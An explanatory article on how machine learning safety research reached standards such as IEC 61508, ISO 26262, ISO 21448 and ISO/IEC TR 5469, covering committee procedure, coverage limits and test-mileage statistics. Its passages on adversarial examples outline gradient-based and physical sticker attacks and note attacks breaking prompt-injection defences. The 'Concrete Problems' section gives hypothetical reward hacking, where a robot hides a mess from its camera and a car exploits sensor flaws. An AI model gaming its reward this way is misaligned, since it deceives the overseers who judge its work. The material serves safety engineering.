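# How research findings on machine learning safety become engineering standards

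## What a safety standard is and how one is written

A safety standard is a published document of rules and advice for designing, building and testing products that could hurt people. Engineers follow such standards when they make lifts, circuit breakers, car brakes and industrial robots. Many engineers now also want to use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a person wrote, and researchers have found many ways these systems fail. Committees have responded with new documents. The main ones are ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, UL 4600 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 for safety-related equipment in general. Which findings reached these documents, and how soon, depended on who sat on the committees and on the procedure they had to follow, with its fixed stages, ballots and waiting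 periods.

### Voluntary documents with binding effects

ISO tells the people who draft its standards that everyone must obey the law but that using a standard is voluntary. In practice, a manufacturer often has little choice. A carmaker can write conformity with a standard into its contract with a supplier of brake controllers, which makes conformity a contractual obligation for the supplier. After an injury, a court deciding whether a manufacturer was careless may take the published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

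Legislators also rely on standards. The European Union's Machinery Directive states essential safety requirements in general terms and leaves most of the engineering detail to standards. A manufacturer who follows a standard listed by the EU (a "harmonised" standard) can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the manufacturer must show compliance some other way. A guide by IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, explains how one standard for machine controls fits under the Directive. *Formal AI Standardization* (Jones and Tan, 2023) describes how a European committee is writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act on the same pattern. A World Trade Organization agreement also gives International Standards a special status and obliges governments, with some exceptions, to base their technical rules on them.

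### ISO, IEC and UL

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are countries, each represented by one national body. IEC deals with electrical and electronic technology and ISO with nearly everything else. They share a joint committee for information technology, whose subcommittee for artificial intelligence had 37 participating and 22 observing countries in 2023. Participating members must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings, while observers may comment. Jones and Tan, who work for the British national body, stress that committees of outside experts write the standards, not the national bodies' staff. Any member may republish the result as a national document. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is ISO/IEC TR 5469 with an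 Indian cover and no changes to the text.

UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, is an American organisation in which countries have no vote. Its arm UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) now issues its standards. UL published its first standard in 1903 and has developed more than 1,700 since, according to ULSE's *Modernizing Our Approach to Standards Development*. A technical committee of volunteers from different interests votes on each proposal, under procedures accredited by the American National Standards Institute. Under its revised procedures, ULSE no longer gives formal interpretations of its standards (ULSE, 2025). A user who finds a requirement unclear can instead propose a change to the wording, which the committee considers like any other proposal.

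### From proposal to review

The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure that ISO and IEC follow, and this edition is the first with a single set of rules for both organisations. Committees that finished before 2026 worked under earlier editions, so the figures below, which describe the current process, may not match the history of every document.

A project starts with a proposal, often from a national body. While the technology matures, a committee can hold a topic as a preliminary item, which lapses after 24 months without a proposal. Members normally have twelve weeks to vote on a proposal. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and at least four of those in favour, or five in a larger committee, commit experts to the work. Without enough experts, even a widely supported proposal does not normally become a project.

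A working group then writes the working draft. National bodies appoint most of the group's experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. A research finding can probably enter the standard most easily at this stage, because the text is still unwritten and an expert who knows the finding can draft a paragraph about it.

When the group agrees on its text, the committee circulates it as a committee draft, for eight weeks by default. National bodies send comments, and the committee must respond to all of them. Further drafts may follow until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process meant to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leaders decide whether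 an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but ISO/IEC state that such opposition is not a veto. The document can therefore go forward even if, for example, an expert still objects that it lacks a strict test for neural networks. The objection is recorded in the minutes, and the party that raised it has a right of appeal.

The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies, including those outside the committee, for a twelve-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. The second condition can be harder to meet. If the only voters are thirty participating members, a vote of 21 to 9 in favour meets the two-thirds rule, but the draft fails because nine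 is more than a quarter of thirty.

If the committee makes technical changes after a successful enquiry vote, the text normally returns as a final draft for another vote, which lasts six weeks and uses the same thresholds. Nobody may change the technical content of the final draft, and comments are held until the next review. If the committee makes no technical changes, the document can go straight to publication.

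At the default lengths, these four periods of voting and comment add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time spent drafting and answering comments. The organisations cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, a deadline that can be extended once by up to 12 months. The committee gives each published document a "stability date", at most five years away for a first edition, and must confirm, revise or withdraw the text before then. It may begin a revision sooner, but a new failure mode published while the final draft is out for voting is too late for that edition.

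### Four kinds of document

Normative text states the requirements a user must meet to claim conformity, and these requirements usually use the verb "shall". Informative text explains or advises. An International Standard normally contains both. Committees can also publish three kinds of document that have lower status and require less agreement.

A technical specification suits a subject still under development, or a draft that failed to win enough support as an International Standard. A committee issues a publicly available specification (PAS) to meet an urgent market need, either as a forerunner of a full standard or by adopting a document from an outside organisation. Both kinds of specification may contain requirements, and competing specifications on the same subject are allowed. A technical report may contain only information, such as a survey of the state of the art or the reasons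 behind a requirement in another document.

| Document | May contain requirements? | Votes in favour needed out of 30 | Life after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | 23 | First review within 5 years, then renewable without limit |
| Technical specification | Yes | 20 | First review within 5 years, then renewable without limit |
| Publicly available specification | Yes | 16 | At most 6 years, then conversion or withdrawal |
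| Technical report | No | 16 | First review within 5 years, then renewable without limit |

The vote counts apply the 2026 thresholds to a ballot in which thirty participating members, and nobody else, vote for or against. Much of the appeal of the lesser documents in a disputed field is that they need fewer votes. A committee split 18 to 12 over how to test a neural network cannot publish an International Standard on it, but it can publish a PAS that contains requirements. ISO describes the PAS as a quick response to market needs, and after six years at most the committee must win agreement on a successor or let the PAS lapse.

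### Functional safety in one machine

Many of the older standards that machine learning has to fit into concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or software systems working correctly. IEC 61508 applies across industries and is the basis for more specialised functional safety standards. IEC (2004) explains functional safety using the example of a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade.

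A blade under a machine's cover is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Risk combines the severity of that harm, which could be a bruise or the loss of a hand, with its probability, which depends partly on how often someone lifts the cover. A designer should first try to remove the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to the user. Functional safety covers only some of these guards and protective devices. It includes a sensor that cuts the power when a motor gets too hot, but not thicker insulation against the same heat, although both make the motor safer.

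For the blade, the hazard analysis leads to a safety function: when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the circuit cuts power to the motor and applies the brake, so that the blade stops within one second. The risk assessment then determines how reliable this function must be. IEC 61508 grades reliability in four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, and the blade's safety function gets SIL 2 in the example. A higher level requires a lower likelihood of dangerous failure and stricter engineering. The level applies to everything the function needs, from the switch under the cover to the brake. Carmakers use a related scale, ASIL, from the standard ISO 26262.

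The function can fail in two ways. One is a random hardware failure, such as the contact in one machine's cover switch sticking after some years. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, separate three stages: the stuck contact is a fault, the controller's false reading that the cover is closed is an error, and the blade that keeps turning is the failure. Engineers can estimate how often contacts stick and fit a second switch.

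The other is a systematic failure. Suppose a programmer typed 50 mm where the specification had 5 mm. Every machine would leave the factory with the same defect, and a second controller running the same program would repeat it. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or a similar factor removes a systematic failure, so the standards try to prevent it through reviewed specifications, disciplined coding and thorough testing, with more rigour at higher integrity levels. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the discipline's focus moved from random failures towards systematic ones as software took over safety functions. A trained model's mistake resembles the programmer's because every copy of the model makes it, but there is no mistyped number to correct.

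### Machine learning terms

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the cover switch with a camera and a machine learning component that stops the blade when it recognises a hand. The developer trains the component's model with an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on a large set of labelled pictures are mostly right. The developer then estimates how often the finished model will be wrong by running it on test data, which are further labelled pictures kept out of training.

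That estimate holds only for pictures like those in the test. If the developer photographed bare hands and the operators put on gloves in winter, the model receives images that differ from its training data, which is called distribution shift. ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls much the same problem "data drift", and its examples include seasonal change and a replaced sensor. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Attackers do not always need access to the digital image, since researchers have produced the effect with stickers on physical objects.

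### Three grades of uptake

A research finding can enter a standard with very different force. Take the finding that image recognition gets worse in lighting that was absent from the training data. A committee writing a standard for the camera-guarded blade could use it in any of these invented clauses:

- **Cited:** "NOTE: Published studies report lower accuracy in lighting that is absent from the training data; see the Bibliography."
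- **Given as guidance:** "The developer should test the hand detector in lighting that is absent from the training data."
- **Made a requirement:** "The developer shall test the hand detector in every lighting condition stated for its use, and shall record the detection rate for each."

A note in a standard states that a problem exists. Guidance also recommends a test for it, but a manufacturer can skip the test and still claim conformity. An assessor can refuse the claim over a missing test only if the standard requires the test.

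Grading technical reports on this scale takes some care, because the current rules don't allow them to contain even recommendations. ISO/IEC TR 5469 often describes good practice in the present tense, as in "Components containing AI technology are inspected for sources of data drift". Such a sentence obliges nobody, but it counts as guidance because it points an engineer to a measure. Requirements also vary in strength. If the committee had written that the developer "shall consider the effect of lighting", the finding would have reached the highest grade, but a manufacturer could have met the clause by writing a paragraph in a file, without running a test.

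## Why the safety standards in force up to 2018 did not fit machine learning

In the mid-2010s, an engineer who wanted to put a neural network into a machine or a car had two main functional safety standards to work from: the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, and the first edition of ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, published in 2011. Both list many methods for preventing software mistakes, and most of these methods presuppose that a person wrote the program to carry out a written specification. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them, called weights.

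### Software as the standards describe it

IEC 61508 arranges software development as a V. Down the left side, developers turn safety requirements into an architecture, then module designs, then code. Up the right side, they test the modules, the assembled program and the complete software against the documents on the left. M. A. Lundteigen's university course text on the standard gives the example of a requirement that the software shall shut down a reactor when the pressure is high. The architecture assigns the shutdown logic to a particular controller, and the detailed design specifies the pressure sensor, PT-101, and the card and channel that carry its signal. An assessor can follow the same chain backwards, from a piece of the program to the hazard it guards against.

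The quality of the whole chain depends on the specification at the top. IEC (2000), the part of the standard that describes techniques, sets the aim of a specification that is "as far as possible, complete", free of mistakes and contradictions, and simple to verify. CASS (2023), a guide for assessors who check software against the 2010 edition, turns such aims into evidence to look for. Every software safety requirement needs a validation case, and the plan must state the input signals and expected outputs beforehand. The design must use an unambiguous notation that people other than the developers can understand. If a team reuses old software that was not developed to the standard and has too little operating history, the team must show reviews and tests of all the code.

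The standards also use code coverage to measure how thorough testing is. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run, and branch coverage is the share of its either-or choices that they have taken both ways. A stricter measure requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The tables of IEC 61508-3, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text reproduces them, list all three with a target of 100%. A programmed rule such as "if the cover is up and the motor is on, cut the power" has few branches, so a tester can run every one. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test image runs nearly all of its code. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network will handle the next image correctly.

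ISO 26262 has the same structure. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition. For each ASIL, from A (the lowest) to D (the highest), the standard grades each technique as highly recommended, recommended, or no recommendation. Among the error-handling techniques, for example, graceful degradation (keeping the vital functions and dropping the rest) is highly recommended at ASIL C and D, while independent parallel redundancy is highly recommended only at ASIL D.

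The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, kept this approach. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) summarize ISO 26262 as checking whether the specified functionality is correctly implemented. They point out that confidence in machine learning depends heavily on testing, because there are no specified requirements to implement.

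### The row on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508's advice against AI comes from one row in a table of architecture techniques, "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", though engineers sometimes cite the standard as advising against AI altogether. A late draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) made no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marked it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports the same grades for the 2010 edition.

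A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but should write down the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should do the same.

The row also covers less than its reputation suggests. IEC describes the technique as software that forecasts and corrects faults in a larger system, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specification and check against it. The two references for the technique date from 1986 and 1989, and one is a textbook on expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Read literally, the row does not cover a network that finds pedestrians, because such a network does not correct faults and its developers have no rules to compare with a specification.

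The engineer at Analog Devices nevertheless took the row as guidance on AI in general, including deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). He found no mention of AI in ISO 26262 and reasoned that carmakers would in theory have to fall back on IEC 61508, though AI already seemed widespread in new cars. Whether the row was read broadly or narrowly made little practical difference. Under the broad reading, a network above SIL 1 needed a special justification. No row addressed the network under the narrow reading, but its developers still had to explain why they had skipped highly recommended methods for design, coding and review. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which reinterprets these tables for AI, lists the row as under review.

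### Adversarial examples

Nobody can test a program on every possible input. Testers therefore divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. IEC 61508 recommends this method, called equivalence class testing. It relies on the program actually treating the inputs in a group alike. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that tiny differences between images can make a neural network treat them differently.

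"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change r that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label l to an image x it had classified correctly. The aim is to minimise the length of r subject to f(x + r) = l, where f is the network's classification and every pixel of x + r must stay between 0 and 1. This problem is generally too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss falls as the network favours the wrong label more, and c sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that worked.

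The team tried this on networks that read handwritten digits, on the photo classifier AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For every image they tried, they found a nearly identical version that the network misclassified. In one set of photographs, AlexNet labelled all the altered versions "ostrich", although a person could hardly see the changes.

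The digit experiments compared designed changes with random noise. One small network got 1.64% of its test digits wrong. Designed changes averaging 0.058 on the pixel scale made it misread every digit in its training set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. An engineer who tested the network with noisy images would have passed it. The failures lie in small pockets of the input space that random sampling rarely reaches but an optimiser can find.

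Some of the altered digits also fooled networks they were not designed for. A larger network misclassified 6.6% of the digits made to fool the small network, and the small network misclassified 20.3% of those made to fool the larger one. The figure reached 87.1% between two simple linear classifiers. This weakens a common remedy for systematic faults, building a second version independently and comparing the answers. Comparing the small network with the larger one would have exposed most of the altered digits, but the networks' mistakes were clearly not independent.

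Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness mainly to how close networks are to linear functions, which add up weighted inputs. A digit image in these experiments has 784 pixels. If an attacker changes each one slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the 784 small effects add up, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. One calculation of the network's gradient gives the direction for every pixel, so the attack takes little computation. On one digit network, it produced errors on 89.4% of test images. Including such images in training, a defence called adversarial training, cut the rate to 17.9% and also slightly reduced the network's mistakes on ordinary digits.

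These attacks changed digital images. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, instead stuck black and white patches on a real stop sign, in positions chosen to work from many distances and angles. The network misread the stop sign as the researchers' chosen target sign in all of the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The experiment showed that an attacker need not touch the car's computer. However, the researchers had trained the network themselves, knew its weights and cropped the images to the sign, so their figures do not measure how often a car on the market would misread such a sign.

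Later research reduced the problem without removing it. The 2024 Bureau of Indian Standards text lists defences such as MagNet and Defense-GAN but notes that both have failed in some scenarios. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported a record 74% accuracy on small photographs under a standard set of attacks. The best models classify nearly all of these photographs correctly when they are not attacked. Language models have related weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) reported attacks that broke twelve recent defences against malicious prompts, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. At least until then, standards committees had no method they could require that would reliably stop a determined attacker.

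### Training data in place of requirements

Learned systems also fail when nobody attacks them. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) examined, without running an experiment, where driverless cars would not fit the V process of ISO 26262. They identified five difficulties: no driver to take over, very complex requirements, algorithms that do not behave identically on each run, learning from examples, and the need to keep operating after a fault. Learning from examples conflicts most directly with the V process. Training data take the place of requirements, so testers have no written statement of correct behaviour to test against. A model may also have learned an accidental feature of its training data that the test data share.

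Their proposals included deploying in stages, starting with easy conditions, and injecting faults to find rare failures sooner. They also suggested pairing a complex component that drives with a simpler one that monitors it and can stop the car. Engineers could then develop the monitor to the existing standards, and the safety argument would depend much less on the learned part. This works well for limits that a conventional program can check, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. It helps less when the monitor would need to recognise a pedestrian.

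In a second paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), Koopman and Wagner listed how to validate learned components on unfamiliar inputs as one of the open technical problems. Test driving alone could not solve this problem, because it would require too many miles.

Others had raised the point about requirements earlier. Salay and colleagues cite a 1996 paper, published before the first edition of IEC 61508 was complete, that proposed what any safety standard should require of neural networks. They also credit Spanfelner and colleagues, who wrote in 2012, a year after ISO 26262 appeared, that the standard assumes fully specified components. Spanfelner's group doubted that anyone could write such a specification for perception. People recognise a pedestrian partly by rules and partly by familiarity with examples, so adding more rules would not complete the specification.

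### How much of ISO 26262 still applied

Of the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, 34 apply to single units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, assumed that machine learning would be used only in units inside a conventionally programmed architecture. They sorted each of the 34 unit techniques into one of three categories: usable as it stands, usable after adaptation, or not applicable.

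About 40% of the software techniques in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, did not apply to machine learning. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a trained model. Many of the techniques that did apply treat the software unit as a black box, so they work however the unit was made. A large share of the highly recommended techniques still applied, but mostly at the lower automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), where less is at stake.

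The 40% figure counts a rule about variable names and a major test method equally, so it does not measure how much safety is lost. It also rests on one team's judgement, although the team published its classification for others to check. The techniques it covers apply to separate software units, and an end-to-end system, where one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, has none. Retraining such a system on slightly different data can also rearrange whatever internal structure an assessor has found. The team advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end designs.

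For the other cases, they proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, for instance by requiring "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead of a particular naming rule. They also wanted specifications for training sets, measures of how well the data cover the expected situations, and fault-finding tools made for machine learning. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) extended this work by going through every requirement in Part 6, adapting those it could to models trained on labelled data, and proposing new requirements to fill gaps. Its conclusion described the understanding of safe machine learning as "still in its infancy".

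Such proposals left a committee with a difficult choice between rules that are easy to audit, such as one about variable names, and a requirement to use "accepted" techniques. That requirement needs a body of accepted practice, which did not yet exist for neural networks. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) still found no generally agreed norms of good practice and recommended using alternative safety arguments in their place.

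### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, were writing about accidents at the same time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five problems, using a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody penalised the damage (side effects), or hide a mess from its own camera to earn its reward (reward hacking). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning (unsafe exploration), or behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in (distribution shift). The fifth problem was how to supervise a system when checking each of its actions is impractical.

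The following year, Salay and colleagues cited the paper in their work on car safety and applied two of its problems to driving. A car might break traffic laws to arrive sooner, or exploit a flaw in its own sensors to avoid a penalty for driving too close to other cars. The researchers thought ISO 26262 could handle such hazards, since an analyst can trace them to a fault in the reward function.

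The 2016 paper's influence on the standards themselves is harder to establish. The Bureau of Indian Standards text has subclauses on "reward hacking" and "safe exploration", and suggests using an independent system to check the rewards that the main system reports. Both ideas count as guidance on the scale of uptake. The text's bibliography of more than 150 entries does not include the paper. Both terms were common by 2024, so the drafters may have taken them from elsewhere.

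### A pedestrian detector under ISO 26262

Suppose a carmaker is developing automatic emergency braking in which a neural network detects pedestrians in camera images and a conventional program decides when to brake. The hazard analysis assigns the function ASIL D. The table shows how each software step applies to the detector. The entries on names, fault injection, boundary values and walk-throughs follow the assessment by Salay and colleagues, and the rest apply the arguments above.

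| Step | Possible for the detector? | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the requirement to a hazard | Yes | Link "identify pedestrians" to the hazard of hitting one |
| Specify the unit completely | No | Write partial rules and a specification for the training data |
| Walk through the code | After adaptation | Read the training program and inspect the data, but not read the weights like code |
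| Avoid reusing variable names | No | Apply the rule only to the ordinary code around the model |
| Inject faults | Yes | Break connections or change weights at random and observe the output |
| Test boundary values | Yes | Test at the greatest required distance or in the dimmest permitted light |
| Measure code coverage | In form only | Reach nearly 100% with one image |
| Add independent redundancy | Yes | Run a second detector with a different model and different training data |

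Even some of the "yes" entries are weaker than they look. Testers can find boundaries for distance and light, but no numerical boundary separates a person in a bulky costume from a statue. Partial rules help a little. Salay's group give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets the program discard some false detections but doesn't help it find pedestrians the network has missed.

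The team therefore has to rely heavily on test data. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in all of 10,000 independent test images. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 10,000. The team can claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. But this claim does not cover wheelchair users if the images contain none.

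Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data alone would lower the error rate enough for a high ASIL. They wanted the standard to also require fault tolerance, through either a second detector or a "safety envelope" that limits the learned component to known safe actions.

Suppose the finished car fails to brake for a man carrying a surfboard. The camera works, the processor has no fault, and the program runs the network exactly as its developers built it. ISO 26262, as Salay and colleagues quote it, ties every hazard to a malfunction, and engineers could disagree about whether one occurred here. Salay and colleagues treated a missed detection as an ordinary failure, a wrong output for a given input, which the existing analysis could handle. Other engineers could argue that the car did what its design allowed and the design was inadequate, so the case falls outside functional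 safety. By 2017 ISO was preparing a separate document for such cases, PAS 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality.

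## Safety of the intended functionality, 2019 to 2022

ISO treated cases like the man with the surfboard as a separate kind of safety problem, in which a car is dangerous although nothing in it has broken. Its *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO/PAS 21448, 2019) includes a similar example. A detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the speed seems implausible. The car may then hit the skateboarder even though every part works as specified.

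Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in the intended function itself. ISO 26262 treats the intended function as safe and covers faults that make the car depart from it. According to ISO (2022), the full International Standard that replaced the 2019 document, the shortcomings could be considered systematic faults but need their own measures. The two standards are therefore meant to be used together on the same system.

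### Origins

According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need for a complement to ISO 26262 emerged while that standard was being revised, from 2016 to 2018. ISO's subcommittee for vehicle electronics, also responsible for ISO 26262, prepared the complement. ISO published it in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a type of document meant to meet urgent market needs quickly. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the need as being for a car safety standard suited to machine learning.

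The underlying problem predates the document, whose longest worked example, on unwanted emergency braking, draws on a talk that Fabris, Priddy and Harris gave at a German car industry conference in 2012. A radar that mistakes a manhole cover for an obstacle poses much the same problem as a network that overlooks a pedestrian, because neither has a fault to repair. The committee could therefore include learned components in the standard without first agreeing on how to test a neural network.

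The 2019 document was mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance that a human supervises. The 2022 edition covers every level of automation, up to cars that need no driver.

### The method, step by step

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. In the table, the manhole cover is ISO's example and the others are illustrations.

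| Scenarios | Example for a radar-based braking system | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | The car ahead stops on a dry road | Keep these and add to them |
| Known, hazardous | A manhole cover returns an echo like an obstacle's | Change the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown, hazardous | An object nobody considered sets off the brakes | Find as many as reasonable effort allows |
| Unknown, not hazardous | The system copes with a scene nobody foresaw | None |

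The team first describes the function and its known limits. It then looks for hazards, leaving the causes until later. In one of ISO's examples, a radar triggers emergency braking when a collision seems imminent. The hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it. The team judges how severe the harm could be and whether the people involved could avoid it. It then sets a target for later testing, such as a maximum rate of false braking, rather than assigning an ASIL.

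The next step is to find the triggering conditions (called "triggering events" in 2019), the circumstances that set off the hazardous reaction. For the radar, they include manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans. Analysts can start from a sensor's known weakness and look for situations that expose it, or start from the weather, the road and the driver and look for weaknesses they expose. A condition that is rare across all cars can still be unacceptable. ISO gives the example of a particular structure that always makes the system brake too hard. A commuter who passes that structure every day would face the hazard every day.

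If the risk is too high, the team modifies the function by improving the sensor or the algorithm, restricting where the function operates, or handing control to the driver. In the radar example, the engineers limit how long or how hard the car brakes by itself, which makes a rear-end collision less severe. They then verify the known hazardous scenarios on a test track, in simulation or on long drives. This leaves only one scenario unsolved, a moving beverage can, which they accept because they assume it is very rare.

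During validation, the team looks for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed. ISO's suggestions include long drives, fleet tests, randomised inputs and simulation. An annex on perception recommends driving in Naples, in Seoul's rush hour and in Las Vegas at night, where the many lights could confuse a camera. It also suggests telling the drivers that they are testing the sound system, presumably so that they drive normally. Finally, the team reviews the evidence and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

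Only the short statements of objectives that open each clause of the 2019 document are normative, or compulsory. For example, the team "shall" identify triggering events, but all the advice on how to find them is informative, or optional. A company can claim conformity by listing the objectives and arguing that it has met them.

### How many miles without a failure

Because nobody can list the unknown scenarios, the evidence about them has to be partly statistical. The calculation for the pedestrian detector and its 10,000 test images works for any number n of independent trials, such as miles of driving. If none of them fails, a tester can exclude, at 95% confidence, any failure rate p for which (1 − p)^n is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

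n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's 55 test cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015.

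The benchmark counts deaths, not fatal crashes. Because one crash can kill several people, fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, and a benchmark based on them would require even more miles. For reported injuries, which are far more common, the requirement drops to 3.9 million miles. Test driving before a car goes on sale can provide some evidence about injuries, but very little about deaths.

The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If one person dies, the same confidence requires about 435 million miles in total. Demonstrating an improvement over human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet that is truly 20% safer would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement at 95% confidence.

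A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that a hundred cars is an arbitrary fleet size. Kalra and Paddock require 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%. A hundred cars would take 400 years to drive that far, but the contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would normally mean that customers already own the cars, so the calculation is more useful to a regulator monitoring cars in use than to an engineer deciding whether to release them.

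### The emergency braking target

ISO's longest example concerns false alarms, which are frequent enough to make test driving more practical. The system in the example can brake at up to 0.9 g at speeds from 5 to 80 km/h. The hazard is needless braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. Analysts simulate many such events with a second car following, varying the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time. They use the results to calculate P, the share of false alarms that end in a collision at a given speed.

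C is the average distance that cars travel between rear-end collisions on roads with that speed limit, taken from accident records. For false alarms to cause collisions no more often than they already happen, the average distance between false alarms must be at least P × C, where P is the probability that a false alarm causes a collision. If C were 10 million kilometres and P were 0.1 (both invented figures), the system could brake needlessly once per million kilometres on average. At that rate it would add about as many rear-end collisions as already occur, so the case for it also depends on how many collisions it prevents.

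ISO sets the validation distance at P × C, adjusted by a safety coefficient. In the invented case, this distance is one million kilometres before any adjustment. A system exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a false alarm, so a run with no false alarms gives only 63% confidence that the system meets the limit. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence requires three million kilometres. ISO argues that the simulation can be conservative enough to make a further statistical margin unnecessary, but engineers can still add one through the coefficient.

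Another annex gives the rule in general form as τ = −ln(1 − α)/λ, where λ is the target rate of incidents, α the confidence and τ the distance to drive without an incident. The accompanying sentence reverses the inequality, saying that such a drive shows a rate "greater than or equal to" λ. The annex also leaves the choice of α to the user. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, which would reduce their 275 million miles to about 64 million.

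### Where the calculation breaks down

The arithmetic holds only if the system stays the same, but ISO expects developers to fix problems as they find them and keep testing until they reach the target. With conventional software, an engineer can often show that a repair does not affect other modules. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any image, so the miles driven before the last retraining are evidence about a different model.

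The test driving must also resemble future use. ISO's sample plan for the braking system puts 5% of the driving in snow, so if a team drives three million kilometres without a false alarm, 150,000 of them are in snow. Those 150,000 kilometres alone rule out only a false alarm rate in snow above one per 50,000 kilometres, which is twenty times the overall limit. A customer in a snowy region such as northern Norway might reasonably want stronger evidence. Repeated drives over the same roads also provide less evidence than the distance suggests, because repeated passes under the same bridge are not independent trials.

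Someone must also notice each failure. Passengers feel needless braking immediately, but if a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there may be no record of the failure unless another sensor captured the scene.

ISO allows several ways to shorten the drive, including simulation and evidence from earlier models. Independent components can shorten it most. If a false alarm requires two detectors to err on the same kilometre, and each errs independently on one kilometre in a thousand, a false alarm would occur on one kilometre in a million. ISO tells engineers to account for any dependence between components, which can be large for neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that images designed to fool one network often fool another.

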